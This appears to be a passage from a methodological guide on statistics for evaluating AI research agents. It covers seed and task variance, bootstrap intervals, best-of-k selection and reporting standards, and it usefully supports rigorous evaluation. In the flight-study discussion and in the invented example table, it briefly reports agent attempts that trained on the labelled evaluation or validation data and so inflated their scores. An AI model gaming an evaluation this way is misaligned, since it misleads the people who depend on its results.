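Averaging over more seeds reduces the value in every row except the map row. For a claim about new maps, the choice of these 64 maps alone leaves an uncertainty of 1.96 × 3.8, or about ±7.4 points, however many seeds the experimenter trains. Reducing that component to ±5 points would take 140 maps.

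Comparing the networks is much easier, because both are tested on the same maps and any difficulty they share cancels out. The network with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and the other 58.9%. Eleven paired seeds are enough to detect a gap of 10 points on these maps. Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for these maps but 178 for new ones, because some maps favour one network over the other.

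The choice of score mattered as much as the number of seeds. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded a yes-or-no result for whether each network had "acquired" the task, defined as a success rate of at least 75% on two checks in a row. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in that result, and replaying the saved networks changed the result for 8 of the 30 networks with memory. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that acquire the task would take 93 seeds, or 46 if each were evaluated three times.

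The same model carries over to tests of research agents with one change. Agents and tasks are crossed if every agent tries every task, but attempts are not, since an agent's third attempt at one task has no connection with its third attempt at another. The sum becomes

score = overall mean + agent + task + (agent × task) + attempt + scoring noise

When two agents face the same tasks, general task difficulty cancels out of the comparison but the agent × task term remains, which limits any claim about which agent is better on new tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, supports using models of this family for AI benchmarks. With only three or four tasks, however, the estimates of the task terms are too uncertain to be much use.

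### Intervals from redrawn tasks and attempts

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for a mean. The evaluator randomly redraws the observed results, with replacement, thousands of times and recalculates the mean each time. The middle 95% of these means is the interval. For a claim about new tasks, the evaluator redraws whole tasks, keeping each task's attempts and scoring runs together. For a claim about the same tasks, the evaluator keeps the tasks fixed and redraws whole attempts within each one. When comparing two agents, the evaluator uses the same redrawn tasks for both.

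Pooling all the runs as if they were independent is a mistake. When Zhou and colleagues calculated intervals by pooling the 495 results for each model, the intervals were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same 99 problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard were too close to separate. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) avoids the mistake without resampling by averaging the three runs at each task and calculating the standard error from those averages.

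*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents at tuning training settings, ran its commercial agents once per task and warns that the intervals for their scores reflect only the choice of tasks. That is too pessimistic, because each task's score already includes the luck of its one attempt. As Zhou and colleagues point out, resampling the tasks therefore accounts for the variation expected from new attempts at new tasks. But single attempts cannot show how much the scores would change if the agent repeated the same tasks.

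Bootstrapping needs a reasonable number of units to resample. With five tasks, it gives an interval for the mean that is only about 63% as wide as the standard t interval, which allows for the small sample.

The bootstrap fails for a maximum. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Majority of the Bests* that the best observed result appears in at least 63% of redrawn sets of the original size, and is the maximum whenever it appears. With the five savings from earlier (10, 12, 15, 20 and 48 steps), the share is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The resulting interval for best-of-5 is 15 to 48 steps, so it ends at the best observed saving. Drawing smaller sets is a known remedy for large samples, but sets of two drawn from five attempts estimate best-of-2, not best-of-5. With so few attempts, printing all the scores is better.

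### What to fix beforehand and what to report

Before the main runs, the evaluator should write down the selection rule, including which score picks the winner, how many attempts compete, what counts as a failure and what disqualifies a submission. Reveron-Fonseca put the plan in a file and logged the file's digital fingerprint, and the software blocked a series of runs from continuing under a changed plan.

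Disqualification needs particular care because it affects the best score far more than the average. In the flight study, ten of the 312 attempts broke the data rules, mostly by training on the labelled evaluation file or using information from the batch of flights they had to score. Those ten included the seven highest scores. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but barely changed the spread of the pairings' averages. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report the results under four exclusion rules, so readers can see which results depend on the rule.

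A report should include:

- every attempt started, with its score
- failures and exclusions, with the reason for each
- training seeds, and whether the agent could choose them
- hardware, time limits and software versions
- the selection rule, and when the evaluator fixed it
- total cost, including abandoned attempts and scoring runs
- the mean or median beside any best-of-k figure, with n and k
- fresh-rerun scores for the submission in the headline

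The following invented results come from six attempts to shorten a 3,000-step training run. The baseline's measurement error is negligible. Scores from individual runs have a standard deviation of 40 steps, and each eligible submission gets four fresh scoring runs.

| Attempt | Best saving the agent saw | Saving in fresh reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 40 |
| 2 | 150 | 70 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 240 | Excluded: trained on the validation text |
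| 5 | Crashed | None |
| 6 | 110 | 60 |

A misleading result line might read:

> Our agent cuts training from 3,000 steps to 2,850, a saving of 5%.

The number is a real measurement, but it is the luckiest score from the best-looking of six attempts. A corrected line from the same data would be:

> In six attempts at one task, the agent saved 32 steps on average (95% interval 0 to 63; median 30). We counted two attempts as zero: one crashed, and we excluded the other's submission, which had shown a saving of 240 steps. By a rule fixed in advance, we kept the eligible submission with the best score during the search. It saved 70 steps in four fresh reruns (95% interval 31 to 109). The expected saving from three attempts under this rule is 60 steps. The six attempts and 16 scoring runs took 140 GPU-hours on H100s. We attach the seeds and logs.

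The best-of-3 estimate of 60 steps doesn't suffer from the winner's curse, because the submission is chosen using scores from the agent's search, while its value is estimated from fresh reruns.

### When one attempt takes a week

The obvious objection is that repeated attempts take a lot of compute. An eight-day attempt on eight GPUs takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and ten such attempts for each of 18 models would take over 270,000. Prime Intellect gives compute as its reason for not averaging over many repeats.

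The objection is sound for the later days of an attempt but much weaker for the first day. Prime Intellect had already run at least three first-day attempts for most models, so reporting their average and spread would need no more GPU time. Outsiders could also calculate these figures, because the company has published its records of every run. Three scores give a poor estimate of one model's variation, but if the models vary by similar amounts, the evaluator can pool the estimate across all of them. With a pooled standard deviation of 48 steps, the mean of three attempts has a standard error of 28, and a difference of more than about 77 steps between two models' means would be significant. That is enough to support the company's division of the models into tiers, but not a ranking within each tier. Ten progress reports from one long attempt cannot replace separate attempts, because they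 all depend on the same early decisions.

A single attempt can still support some claims. Fresh reruns of the submitted code show how good that code is, and a genuine success shows that the agent is capable of it. If the effect is much larger than the variation, one attempt is also a fairly good guide to typical performance. In the flight study, all 302 attempts that followed the rules beat the starting code, so almost any one of them would have correctly shown that agents can improve it. Sahu and Pandey estimate that five or fewer training runs can show that their method works, but that telling two of its noisier results apart takes about 46 runs of each.

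One failed run proves much less. In an early draft, Sahu and Pandey reported no correct clicks in 14 tries on a filter button and concluded that training could not teach the skill. They withdrew the claim after the five seeds described earlier scored from 0% to 86%.

With two attempts, the agent's true median has a 50% chance of lying between the two scores. With three, it has a 75% chance of lying between the lowest and the highest. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate from 29% to 100%, and three failures with a rate from 0% to 71%. An evaluator with so few attempts should report every score and avoid ranking agents whose scores are close. For the top entry on Prime Intellect's leaderboard, the evaluator could report that Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in one attempt of 8.7 days, then give the number of attempts started and the first-day score of each.
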